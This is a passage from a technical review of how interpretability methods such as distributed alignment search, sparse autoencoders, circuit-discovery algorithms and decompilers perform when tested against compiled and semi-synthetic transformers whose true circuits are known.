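If the fourth token is "x" in the base but not in the source, swapping along v adds −0.966 × 0.259 = −0.25 to the `frac_prevs` dimension. The head then adds its usual 1/2, so the output is 1/4. If only the source has "x" there, the swap adds 0.25, which is also correct. On four-letter inputs, the swap always matches the program at the last token, although v has no `is_x` component. DAS could find this direction as easily as the true one, since both have zero loss.

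Adding a fifth token distinguishes the swap along v from a change to `is_x`. Changing `is_x` at the fourth token should also move the fifth output by 1/5, because the head averages over all earlier tokens, but the swap along v leaves that output unchanged. A second test is to remove the disconnected part of v. This leaves only the `frac_prevs` dimension, which is 0 in both inputs, so swapping it does nothing.

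Makelov's team ran the second kind of check on GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in the indirect-object task. They searched in the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP, which the published circuit leaves out, and in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the average percentage by which each swap reduced the gap between the right and wrong names' scores. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

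| what the experiment swaps | share of the gap removed | answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| the whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

One direction inside the MLP seems to control almost half of the model's preference, but swapping the entire layer has a small opposite effect. Most of the direction's apparent effect depends on a component that cannot influence the output by itself. MLPs have many such dimensions because the hidden layer is larger than the output. In GPT-2 small, the MLP maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer don't affect the MLP's output.

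Some metrics would make the false positive easy to miss or dismiss. The MLP direction has almost no effect when measured by flipped answers, which is close to how IIA works. Makelov and his colleagues prefer to measure the score gap because several components can share a signal. Three components that each removed half the gap would together change the answer.

Such directions may not always be illusions. The team points out that in the three-unit network, the labels depend on the choice of axes. After a suitable rotation, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. The MLP in GPT-2 could likewise contain two real representations of name order whose effects normally cancel. The team finds this implausible, since it would mean that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair. In a compiled model, the program specifies which dimension carries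 the variable, so there is no need to judge plausibility.

Makelov et al. think the residual stream of a trained model is less prone to this kind of false positive than the inside of an MLP. Tracr's residual stream is an exception because it always contains some dimensions that are still empty and others that no layer will read again. A test of DAS on compiled models would therefore have to check for these false positives, even though the models are simple.

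### Alignments that fit any program

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. The researcher transforms the activations, swaps some of the transformed coordinates and transforms back.

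They prove that with this freedom, any network fits any algorithm for its task perfectly, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network solves the task

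Roughly, if the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can compute the program's variables and then select activations that lead to the required output. The network only supplies the input and converts the selected activations into the output.

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it from limited data. To test this in practice, Sutter's team repeated the equality experiment with a three-layer network and three kinds of map: no transformation, a linear map, and an invertible neural network. With linear maps, the IIA dropped sharply at the third layer. This drop had seemed to show where the network stops storing the two equalities separately. With the neural map, the IIA was near its maximum at every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

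The results on language models were more extreme. The candidate program for the indirect-object task had one variable, recording the order of the names. Neural maps aligned this program perfectly with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, even before the models were trained. The two smallest models never learn the task. In the largest, an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, although the model only begins to do the task at about step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and was close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

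None of the maps fit one candidate program, which copied the first object and then computed the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their neural map was too small for this program. So flexible maps do not fit every program in practice, but a failure may only reflect the size of the map.

Researchers have debated how powerful a probe should be, because a more powerful probe finds more but makes it less clear whether the network or the probe computed the result. One proposed remedy is to control for how much the probe can memorise. This would help little on `frac_prevs`, where a linear probe can learn any random labelling of the four letters. The control would discount a perfect score for `is_x` as much as a perfect score for detecting "a", although the program uses only `is_x`.

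A flexible alignment can fit a wrong program even when the true one is known. Compiled models exactly meet the assumption that activations preserve all the information in the input, because their residual stream keeps every token through the last layer. But knowing the true program allows a check that isn't possible with trained models. Researchers can run the same search on a program that gives the right outputs but is known to be wrong, and see whether it scores lower. If the method accepts both programs, it has not identified the one the model runs, even if the true program's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

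### Tests against known variables

Almost no published work tests probes or DAS against the variables of a compiled or semi-synthetic model. Lindner and colleagues proposed training classifier probes on Tracr models to see what results the probes give when the representations are fully understood, but did not run the experiment. Gupta and colleagues used their semi-synthetic models only to compare circuit-discovery methods.

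Semi-synthetic models would suit a test for false positives, because a researcher could run DAS on a component that training has kept out of the circuit. Any direction DAS found there would either be dormant or mean that training had failed to keep the component out.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with other methods, but on trained language models, where the variables are hypotheses. The other methods learn a mask that selects which neurons or sparse autoencoder features (learned directions) to swap. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

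| method | science questions: the answer | science questions: the answer's position | addition: the carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88% (99%) | 74% (84%) | 54% (65%) |
| mask over neurons | 85% (100%) | 69% (82%) | 47% (58%) |
| mask over autoencoder features | 74% (94%) | 55% (67%) | 38% (55%) |
| swapping the whole vector | 68% (100%) | 47% (72%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS has the best average on all three variables, and autoencoder features do worse than plain neurons. DAS is also the only method here that fits its directions to the candidate program, so it has an advantage on any test that scores agreement with that program.

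The last column shows low scores for the variable that records whether adding the ones digits of two numbers carries a one. Mueller's team suggests that the models may have no such variable or may encode it non-linearly. The low scores could also mean that the method failed to find a variable that is there. On a compiled adder, that failure would be the only explanation left.

Sparse autoencoders have had one direct test on Tracr models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) use them to find the attention heads in a circuit. They train an autoencoder on the heads' outputs for inputs that use the circuit and inputs that do not, then look for heads that activate features found only in the first group. The area under the ROC curve was 1.0 on each of four compiled models, which reverse a list, compute `frac_prevs`,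 sort a list and sort by frequency.

The perfect score is weak evidence that the method works. A compiled model runs the same program on every input, so no input switches its circuit off. O'Neill and Bui therefore made the contrasting examples by altering the heads' queries, keys and values directly. They added random noise where the corresponding weight matrix was all zeros, and otherwise set the vector to zero. The parts the model uses were thus altered differently from the parts it doesn't, and the method only had to detect this difference. They acknowledge that they expected good results for this reason. The test also scored which parts of a head belong to the circuit, and did not check whether any feature matched a variable of the program.

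In principle, an autoencoder should recover the values at the nodes of a known circuit. Gupta's team left autoencoders out because each of its models performs one task and so has too few features to show superposition.

In `frac_prevs`, four letters can each appear at five positions, so there are only 20 possible vectors after the first MLP, apart from the one at the start marker. An "x" at a given index switches on three dimensions besides the constant: the stored token, the index and `is_x`. An autoencoder is usually penalised by the sum of its feature activations, with each feature's direction fixed at length 1. Three separate features would add 3 to the penalty, while a single feature for the combination would add √3, or about 1.7. An autoencoder with 20 features can therefore do best by using one feature for each vector, and none of its features would be `is_x`.

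With a smaller list of features, the autoencoder should still merge the stored "x" with `is_x`, since they always occur together. The merged direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with `is_x`, so it would count as a partial failure under a similarity-based score. But swapping it changes both dimensions by the right amount and gives the correct output of 1/4.

The closest recent test with many features uses a language model that was trained rather than compiled. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 hidden units but keeps only the eight most active at each position, so the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. This is the kind of decomposition that a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find.

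They trained an autoencoder on the output of one MLP and compared it with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, as in the MLP itself. For each true vector, the team found the most similar learned one and averaged the cosine similarities:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

where the u's are the N true vectors and the r's are the learned ones. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. With 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions, the score would be about 0.24. The autoencoder had also reproduced the MLP's output well, with a normalised error of 0.038 against 0.01 for the transcoder. It can therefore reconstruct activations accurately while its directions are far from the ones the network adds up. The transcoder still came out ahead when the team changed the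 number of active features or used other types of autoencoder.

The setup favours the transcoder, which has the same form as the MLP it imitates and so could have matched it perfectly. Both methods were also given the correct numbers of total and active features, which researchers don't know for an ordinary model. Even so, neither recovered the true vectors closely.

The ground truth here is also weaker than in a compiled model because nobody wrote this network's program. We know which vectors each MLP adds up, but not what they mean. To check their meaning, Korznikov's team had a language model describe what activates a unit and then predict from the description when the unit would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for units in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

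## How compiled models differ from trained ones

If a method recovers a known circuit, that may be because the model is easier to analyse than an ordinary one. Lindner and colleagues, who built Tracr, list many of its simplifications. Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which trains a new network to follow the program, removes only some of them.

| compiled models | semi-synthetic models too? | makes things easier for | makes things harder for |
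|---|---|---|---|
| most weights are zero | no | methods that read weights, and ablation | no obvious method |
| each variable has its own coordinates | no | probes and swaps of single coordinates | methods that learn a rotation, which lose their advantage |
| attention is almost all-or-nothing | not necessarily | reading attention patterns | gradient estimates |
| no layer normalisation | yes | methods that add up components' contributions | no obvious method |
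| one task per model | nearly always | circuit discovery | sparse autoencoders |
| tiny size | yes | slow, exhaustive methods such as ACDC | methods whose main strength is speed |
| one definite answer, not a probability for each next token | mostly | methods that look only for components that favour the right answer | scores that compare probabilities |

In a Tracr model, an idle component has weights of exactly zero, so ablating it changes nothing. In a trained network, nearly every component writes something to the residual stream, and researchers must decide how small an effect is too small to count. Gupta and colleagues point out that compressing the residual stream doesn't remove this difference, because a component with all-zero weights still writes zero. They argue that researchers cannot use such unrealistic networks to tune the assumptions built into a circuit-evaluation method.

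Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates, which removes the difficulty that distributed alignment search (DAS) was designed to solve. On Llama-3.1 8B, DAS did better on average than a mask over neurons. On a Tracr model, the mask could select the variable's coordinates, so DAS would not improve on it.

A language model runs many computations at once, so a discovery method has to separate the circuit for one task from everything else. A model that performs only one task doesn't test this ability. Gupta and colleagues name the single task and small size as the main limitations of their semi-synthetic models. The slowness of methods such as ACDC is also easy to miss on a small model.

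The last row of the table reflects a limit of RASP. A RASP program returns one definite output, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. As Lindner and colleagues note, circuits in real models often contain components that raise or lower the probability of particular tokens, which RASP can't express. Tracr only ensures that the right label gets the highest score, so the exact probabilities mean little. A method could therefore pass every test on compiled models and still mishandle components that lower the probability of the right answer.

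### What layer normalisation changes

Most language models rescale the residual stream each time a layer reads it. Layer normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta$$

where x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of x, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. The denominator depends on everything in the stream, so a component can change what a later layer reads from a coordinate without writing to that coordinate.

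Suppose the residual stream has four coordinates and one component has written (3, −1, −1, −1). The variance is 3, so after layer normalization with γ = 1 and β = 0, the next layer reads 3/√3 = 1.73 from the first coordinate. If a second component adds (0, 4, −4, 0), the stream becomes (3, 3, −5, −1), the variance rises to 11, and the reading drops to 0.90. Zero-ablating the second component would therefore almost double the reading, even though that component wrote nothing to the first coordinate. In a compiled model, which has no layer normalization, the reading is 3 with or without the second component.

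Without normalisation, the product of one component's write matrix and another's read matrix describes the connection between them exactly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* points out that in typical transformers this product is correct only up to a rescaling that changes with the input. The semi-synthetic models it uses inherit Tracr's architecture, so testing a method on them doesn't show whether it can handle the rescaling.

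This difference may be less serious than it looks. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, whose work on extracting programs is described below, cite evidence that researchers can fine-tune trained language models to replace layer normalisation with a fixed linear step, with little loss of performance.

### How close semi-synthetic models come to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues measured realism in two ways. In one, they took the `frac_prevs` task and compared the weights in the first MLP's output matrix across four models: the Tracr model, a model trained with SIIT, one trained with plain interchange intervention training (IIT), and one trained on the task in the ordinary way. They centred the weights and computed the KL divergence between their histograms.

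They also ran ACDC on each kind of model at a range of thresholds, set everything ACDC rejected to its mean, and recorded the remaining accuracy. They then correlated two models' accuracies across thresholds and averaged the result over five tasks.

| models compared | KL divergence of weights | correlation of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary and Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| ordinary and SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
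| ordinary and IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Tracr and SIIT | 9.83 | 0.64 |
| Tracr and IIT | 9.89 | 0.56 |
| SIIT and IIT | 0.04 | 0.79 |

By both measures, SIIT models are much closer to ordinary networks than Tracr models are. IIT models are slightly closer still. Gupta's team thinks this is probably because IIT leaves more components unrestricted, but adds that the gap is too small to support any substantial claim. It is therefore unclear whether the strictness loss, which makes the answer key more reliable, also makes the models less realistic.

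The histograms are weak evidence because they ignore where each weight sits. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix would destroy its function but leave its histogram unchanged. Rotating a Tracr model's residual stream would fill in many of the zeros and probably bring its histogram closer to that of a trained model, although the model would still run the same program in the same way.

The correlations are more informative about how a model responds to a discovery method, but two falling curves tend to correlate even if they fall for different reasons. If one model's accuracy at five thresholds were 100%, 100%, 80%, 40% and 20%, and another's were 100%, 90%, 50%, 30% and 20%, the correlation would be 0.94 despite a 30-point gap at the third threshold.

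The models in these comparisons also differ from the ones in the benchmark. To make the comparison fair, Gupta's team gave the SIIT and ordinary models the same architecture as the Tracr model, without the spare attention heads that most of the published models have. The ordinary model is a tiny network trained on the same toy task. The results therefore support the claim that SIIT models resemble small networks trained on small tasks, but they don't show whether SIIT models resemble language models.

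### What training learns when a program exists

A network trained with SIIT can have natural-looking weights and still run an unnatural algorithm, because SIIT forces it to follow a program that someone chose, and ordinary training might have found a different one. Weiss's team had already seen such differences on sorting and reversal, and Shaw and colleagues studied them more systematically with their ALTA compiler.

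Three programs compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Two of them carry a running answer along the string, one position per layer. One of these finds the left neighbour by its position number and the other by its relative distance. The third program counts the ones with a single attention head and uses the MLP to look up whether the count is odd, so it needs only one layer. All three compile to models with 100% accuracy.

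To predict what training could learn from a limited set of examples, Shaw's team removed every rule, and every condition within a rule, that a program didn't need to produce the same outputs on the training inputs. For example, the counting program never needs its rule for 21 ones when training strings have at most 20 tokens, so they removed that rule.

They also prove a link between this procedure and training, but only for the MLP's weights and for a loss that adds a penalty on large weights to the error in reproducing the program's steps. If the training inputs need every part of the program, the compiled weights are a strict optimum of this loss with respect to changing one weight at a time, though training may not reach them. If the program has parts that the training inputs never need, the compiled weights are not a strict optimum even in this limited sense.

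The stripped-down programs behave very differently on strings of 21 to 40 tokens:

| program | stripped-down version on longer strings |
|---|---|
| running answer, numbered positions | fails, because it has no encoding for the new positions |
| running answer, relative positions | correct at every length |
| count, then look up | correct only if the string has no more ones than the training strings had |

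In one experiment, the team trained the MLP to reproduce every intermediate value of a program and compiled the remaining weights. The networks succeeded and failed in the same places as the stripped-down programs. So even when a network is trained on every intermediate value, it learns only as much of the program as the examples require.

All the transformer variants trained in the ordinary way, on inputs and answers alone, behaved like the counting program. They handled some longer strings but failed on strings with more ones than they had seen in training. In principle, a transformer with shared weights and enough layers could have learned the version with relative positions, which needs 7 rules, compared with 31 for counting. Training therefore doesn't seem to favour the program with the fewest rules, and the results fit a preference for fewer layers better. Because the comparison rests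 on where the networks fail, it is evidence that they share the counting program's limits, but not that they contain its circuit.

The same gap appeared on SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands into actions. The stripped-down ALTA program solved all of the hardest test splits, so the training examples contain enough information to determine a general solution. Ordinary transformers with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers generalised poorly, and adding layers didn't help.

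Testing a method on a compiled model that carries a running parity through twenty layers shows whether the method can follow a long chain of steps, but training on the parity task did not produce such a chain.

### Programs extracted from trained transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took the reverse approach in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They trained small GPT-2-type transformers on algorithmic tasks and simple formal languages, then tried to turn each one into a short program in a variant of RASP.

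Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program. Each variable stands for one path that information can take, such as "the tokens, as averaged by head 3". Before the first layer there are two variables, the tokens and the positions. With four heads there are 11 after the first layer, and each further layer multiplies the number by about five. The rewriting is exact only if layer normalisation is linear, so the team replaces each normalisation step with a fitted linear one. This replacement works well on some models and badly on others.

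The full program is far too long to read, so the method prunes it with learned masks similar to those in Subnetwork Probing. Finally, it tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations from a library, such as "select the positions where the key equals the query". A program counts as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the network at every position scored during training.

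One network was trained to find the most frequent character in a string. It had four layers with four heads each, and its full program was 16,201,616 lines long. A one-layer network for the same task had a 56-line program. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs, in which a head averages the tokens and the most common one gets the highest score.

The team trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested on strings of 51 to 150. Networks generalised to the longer strings on 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method extracted programs from them. It also succeeded on 9 of the 14 formal languages on which networks generalised. It failed whenever a network didn't generalise.

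Training sometimes finds a short program, but it may not be the one a person would have written for Tracr. Tracr's sorting program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and uses the count as its place in the list. Huang's team extracted a different algorithm from a trained sorter that writes out the sorted list one number at a time. At each step, to find the smallest number larger than the one just written, a head scores numbers slightly above it highest and larger ones lower. On 10, 15, 4, 9, once the model has written 9, the head attends most to 10 and less to 15, and the MLP sharpens this into a definite choice. When no larger number remains, the attention spreads out and the MLP signals the end of the list.

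Part of the difference comes from the format, since a RASP program has to produce the whole list at once. But the trained head also prefers the nearest of the larger numbers. A RASP selector could select all the larger numbers but couldn't favor one of them, because it either picks a number or doesn't.

Other extracted programs are close to what a person would write, with small irregularities. For strings of brackets nested at most four deep, a head averages all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker occurs once, so its share equals that of a single bracket. The MLP allows another opening bracket only while the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the difference is 1/4 and the limit is 4/4. In the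 networks for depths 2 and 12, the head weights opening and closing brackets unequally, and the rest of the program is more complicated to compensate.

For one copying task, the team found different programs in two networks. One stored combinations of three tokens in a single large variable, while the other worked entirely through attention. An interpretability method that attributed the same program to both networks would be wrong about one of them.

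These successes come from favourable cases. For each task, Huang's team trained networks of many sizes and kept the one that generalised best. The tasks come from research on which problems have short RASP programs. The team doesn't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, but thinks parts of one might.

The failures are harder to interpret. When the method fails on a network that doesn't generalise, the team concludes that the network probably uses shortcuts instead of a compact program. That is plausible, but this reading makes it hard to tell when the method has missed a program that is there. The team acknowledges that this can happen, for instance when the linear replacement for layer normalisation doesn't work. On five formal languages, the method failed although the network generalised. Running the method on semi-synthetic models would show how often it misses a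 known program, but those models have no layer normalisation, so they couldn't test the linear replacement, which is the step most likely to fail.

### A decompiler trained on Tracr weights

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to translate the compiled weights back into code. This transformer's design resembles a speech-recognition model, but its input is weight matrices instead of sound. The researchers flattened each matrix into one long vector and labeled it with its shape, position and function in the network.

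They report that the decompiler reproduces more than 30% of test programs exactly, and that more than 70% of its programs do the same thing as the original. The two figures come from different ways of running it:

| how the decompiler writes each part of the program | identical to the original | same outputs as the original | compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| after seeing the correct program up to that point | 30% | 41% | 60% |
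| after seeing only what it has written itself | 26% | 73% | 91% |

Only the second row applies when nobody knows the program. The programs in the first row often don't work because the decompiler makes each choice as if all its earlier choices had matched the original program. If it picks a different but equally valid step, it doesn't take this into account when choosing the next one.

The test may also be easier than it sounds. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 5% were exact duplicates of others, and about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs. The 1,000 test programs came from the same kind of random generator. The training set is more than fifty times the size of that sample, so it probably contains exact copies of more than 5% of the test programs.

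The decompiler almost certainly depends on the regularity of Tracr's weights. Tracr always compiles a given program in the same way, with each variable in its own labelled dimension, so a given pattern of zeros and ones indicates a given operation. Rotating the residual stream would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but alter nearly all of its weight matrices, and the decompiler was not trained on rotated models. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that trained weights are dense and unstructured, and suggest training the decompiler on compressed Tracr models, whose projection is learned by gradient descent. The decompiler's size is another obstacle, since it has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles.

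Rotating the residual stream would not affect Huang's method. For a head that compares tokens with positions, the method multiplies the token embeddings, the head's query and key matrices, and the position embeddings into a single grid of scores, and the rotation cancels out in the product. The method also checks its result by changing the network and observing the output, while the decompiler never runs the network.

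### Whether rankings carry over to language models

Known circuits would still be useful if discovery methods ranked in the same order on them as on language models. This is hard to check because researchers score the two kinds of model differently. They can measure how well a circuit preserves behaviour on both, but they can count correct edges only when the circuit is known. The two scores conflict even on the same models. The averages below come from the 16 test models in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, with the circuit performance ratio (CPR) as the behaviour score.

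| method | average precision against the known circuit | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.945 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.956 |
| edge-level SP | 0.509 | 0.952 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.831 |
| node-level SP | 0.352 | 0.861 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.6, where 1 would mean the same order. EAP-IG ranks first at finding the correct edges but third at preserving behaviour. If the order changes again on a language model, the cause could be the score rather than the model.

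Mueller and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. On language models, they find that attribution methods such as EAP and methods that learn masks do better than the alternatives, with EAP-IG-inputs usually performing best. On their one model with a known circuit, EAP-IG-inputs did worse than plain EAP, but one model is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

The rankings agree in some respects. A version of EAP-IG is at or near the top on INTERPBENCH, the 2026 test models and MIB, although not always the same version. ACDC did well on both sets of known circuits, but MIB doesn't include it, so there is no comparable result on language models. Arad and colleagues report that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in their competition, but only by behaviour scores.

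ACDC clearly outperformed node-level SP on INTERPBENCH, but it had no clear lead when Conmy's team earlier judged the two mainly against circuits found by hand in language models. The ranking may depend on the type of model. Errors in the hand-found circuits are a simpler explanation, since scoring against a wrong circuit lowers the scores of good methods along with bad ones and narrows the gap between them.

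All these rankings measure how well methods locate a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks leave out the next step, explaining what each component does, and uses INTERPBENCH to build a test of it. A method that ranks well at locating circuits may not be good at explaining what their components do.

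### A minimum bar, or a prediction of failure

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". Compiled models will always be simpler than real ones, and they are more likely to fit how researchers already think about transformers. A method can exploit this simplicity, so passing the test proves little. For example, as described above, the decompiler relies on Tracr's fixed layout, and a method that adds up contributions benefits from the absence of layer normalisation.

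Gupta and colleagues describe INTERPBENCH as a worst-case analysis, and say that a method that can't find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The term "worst-case" is confusing, because the argument holds only if the INTERPBENCH models are the easiest a method will face, so that failing on them means failing on harder ones too.

That argument holds only if known models are easier in every respect that matters to the method. Gupta's results are a reason to doubt this. Plain EAP did worst of the five methods, and the team suspects this was because training the models to a perfect score on the swap tests had made their gradients very small.

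Small gradients come mostly from tasks with one certain answer. When a model is nearly certain of the right answer, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output logits is close to zero. If a language model gives the right word a probability of 0.6, the slope with respect to that word's logit is 0.4 in size, so a method that fails because of tiny slopes could work well on the language model. The failure would carry over to a language model's near-certain predictions, such as those in the middle of a long word. Using the logit difference instead of the loss would partly avoid it, because the slope of that difference with respect to the two logits is 1 and −1 however confident the model is.

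Later results are consistent with this doubt. The 2026 comparison used a partly overlapping set of models, with settings tuned on other known circuits. When no method could return more edges than the true circuit has, EAP had higher median precision and recall than both versions of SP, although edge-level SP had the higher average precision. Attribution methods are also among the best at preserving behaviour on language models. Anyone who had treated the original result as a prediction would have dropped EAP too early.

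Gupta's team suggests the training target only as a possible cause. A direct test would run EAP on copies of a semi-synthetic model saved at different stages of training. If EAP got worse as the model approached a perfect score on the swap tests, the training would be the cause. However, the earlier copies follow the program less strictly, so their answer key is also less reliable.

Lindner et al. warn that some methods might rely on features that real models have and compiled models lack. A useful method could therefore fail on compiled models, which weakens the case for using them as a minimum bar. Whether a failure on a compiled model predicts failure on a trained one depends on its cause. ACDC drops one of two edges when either is enough on its own, and this failure should carry over because backup heads in GPT-2 small create the same situation. EAP gives near-zero scores to the edges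 that steer attention in Tracr's sorter because the compiler multiplies attention scores by 100. That failure may not carry over, since a trained head need not have such extreme attention scores.
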